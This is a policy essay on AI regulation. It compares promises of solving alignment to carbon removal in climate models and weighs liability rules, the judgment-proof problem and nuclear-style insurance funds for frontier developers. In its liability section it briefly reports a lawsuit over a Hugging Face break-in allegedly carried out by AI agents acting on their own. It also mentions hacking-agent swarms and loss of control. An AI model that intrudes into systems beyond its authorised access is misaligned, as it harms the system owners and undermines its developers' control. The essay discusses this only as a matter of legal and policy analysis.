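This history doesn't prove that the promises caused the delay. Governments had many other reasons to avoid cutting emissions, including the oil industry's influence and the cost, and they might have delayed just as long without any talk of carbon removal. Experiments on individuals have had mixed results. In Germany, Merk and colleagues found in 2016 that people who learned about reflecting sunlight bought more carbon offsets afterwards, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. In the United States, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that reading about carbon removal made people feel less threatened by climate change, which lowered their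 support for cutting emissions.

OpenAI said in 2023 that it aimed to solve the main technical problems of alignment within four years. Several developers plan to use AI systems for much of this research, so the solution would come from a technology that doesn't fully exist. Strict rules look like an unnecessary expense to an official who believes the problem will soon be solved.

There is little evidence that officials have reasoned this way. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI can do. The Trump administration talks about competition with China and the benefits of innovation. If the promise of an alignment solution has delayed any law, officials have not said so publicly. An experiment like the ones on climate would help show whether such promises affect support for regulation. Some participants would read about a company's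 plan to solve alignment, and then all participants would say how much regulation they want.

The parallel with carbon removal in the climate models is stronger inside the companies. A developer that expects to solve alignment along the way has a reason to keep building now. Amodei thinks that with the right choices, the risks can become "very small". If he is right, continuing carefully makes sense. But if Lifland's group is right that the work will take many years, that expectation resembles the carbon removal in the models, because it relies on a large future solution to make today's course look acceptable.

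Relying on advanced AI to solve alignment is in one respect worse than relying on new forests to absorb carbon. Planting forests doesn't require anyone to burn more coal first, but the alignment plan requires somebody to build advanced AI, which gives developers a reason to hurry. A safeguard can have a milder version of this effect. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons allowed it to release models that its own rules would otherwise have kept off the market. That may have been a good decision, but it gave more people access to a powerful model, even as the filters reduced the risk from each one.

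In other respects the AI case is more hopeful. Wind turbines and insulation already existed in 1992, so waiting for something better was a choice, whereas nobody had a proven method of aligning superintelligence in 2023. Amodei may also be right that researchers couldn't have learned much from the models of the time. The deadlines are much shorter too. A politician who relies on carbon removal in 2070 will never have to explain why it failed, but OpenAI's four-year deadline is July 2027, when most of the people who made and heard that promise can still be asked about it.

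### Who pays when a promise fails

The arrangements differ a good deal in who has to act and who can check:

| Promise or proposal | Who must act | Who checks | Who pays if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord's four layers | The six signatories | Their own staff, boards and chosen auditors | People harmed, unless they can win in court |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with OpenAI promising to follow | The evaluators | The public, if a company ignores what they find |
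| Six-week training delay | Anthropic | Anthropic and its evaluators | The public, if the extra work doesn't improve safety |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic and its evaluators | The public, if research still outruns safety work |
| Federal law with a 60- to 90-day wait | Congress, then every frontier developer | Auditors, evaluators and a government agency | Taxpayers for weak enforcement, the public for any harm |
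| International limits | The US, China and other governments | Nobody yet | People everywhere |
| A solution to alignment | Developers' researchers | Other researchers, if they get access | People everywhere |

The company may lose time, money or its reputation, but most of the damage from a serious failure would fall on people who had no part in the promise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions by frontier developers, and that reducing the risk would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies. Duball quotes the remark in his report on the Accord.

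Liability can shift some of the cost back to developers. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, as well as the state's case. The plaintiffs rely on California's computer crime law and argue that OpenAI is responsible even if the agents acted on their own. Anthropic told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it wasn't clear which laws would apply.

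How much of the cost of harm a developer pays depends on the liability rule. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, which is how negligence law generally works. Mowshowitz strongly agrees that a new federal law shouldn't weaken this kind of liability. But under a rule based on fault, victims bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented. Those might be the most expensive accidents if nobody in the industry yet knows how to keep an advanced model under control. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

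Even strict liability can leave a company with too little reason to prevent an accident when the damage would exceed what the company is worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion faces a 1% chance of an accident that would do $5 trillion in damage, and a safeguard that removes the risk costs $20 billion. The safeguard would save society an expected $50 billion. But the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so the safeguard would save it at most an expected $10 billion, and a company that looked only at its own losses wouldn't buy it.

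Amodei fears that a swarm of hacking agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The largest developers might be able to pay that much, though it would probably ruin a smaller one. Even the largest could not cover the damage from a pandemic or a lasting loss of control.

In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't cover a major nuclear reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act now requires reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress has to decide how to cover anything more. The arrangement is partly a subsidy, since the public carries the largest risks. But it settles in advance who will pay first and how much, and it gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Neither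 Amodei's five principles nor the Accord's four layers include a fund of this kind.
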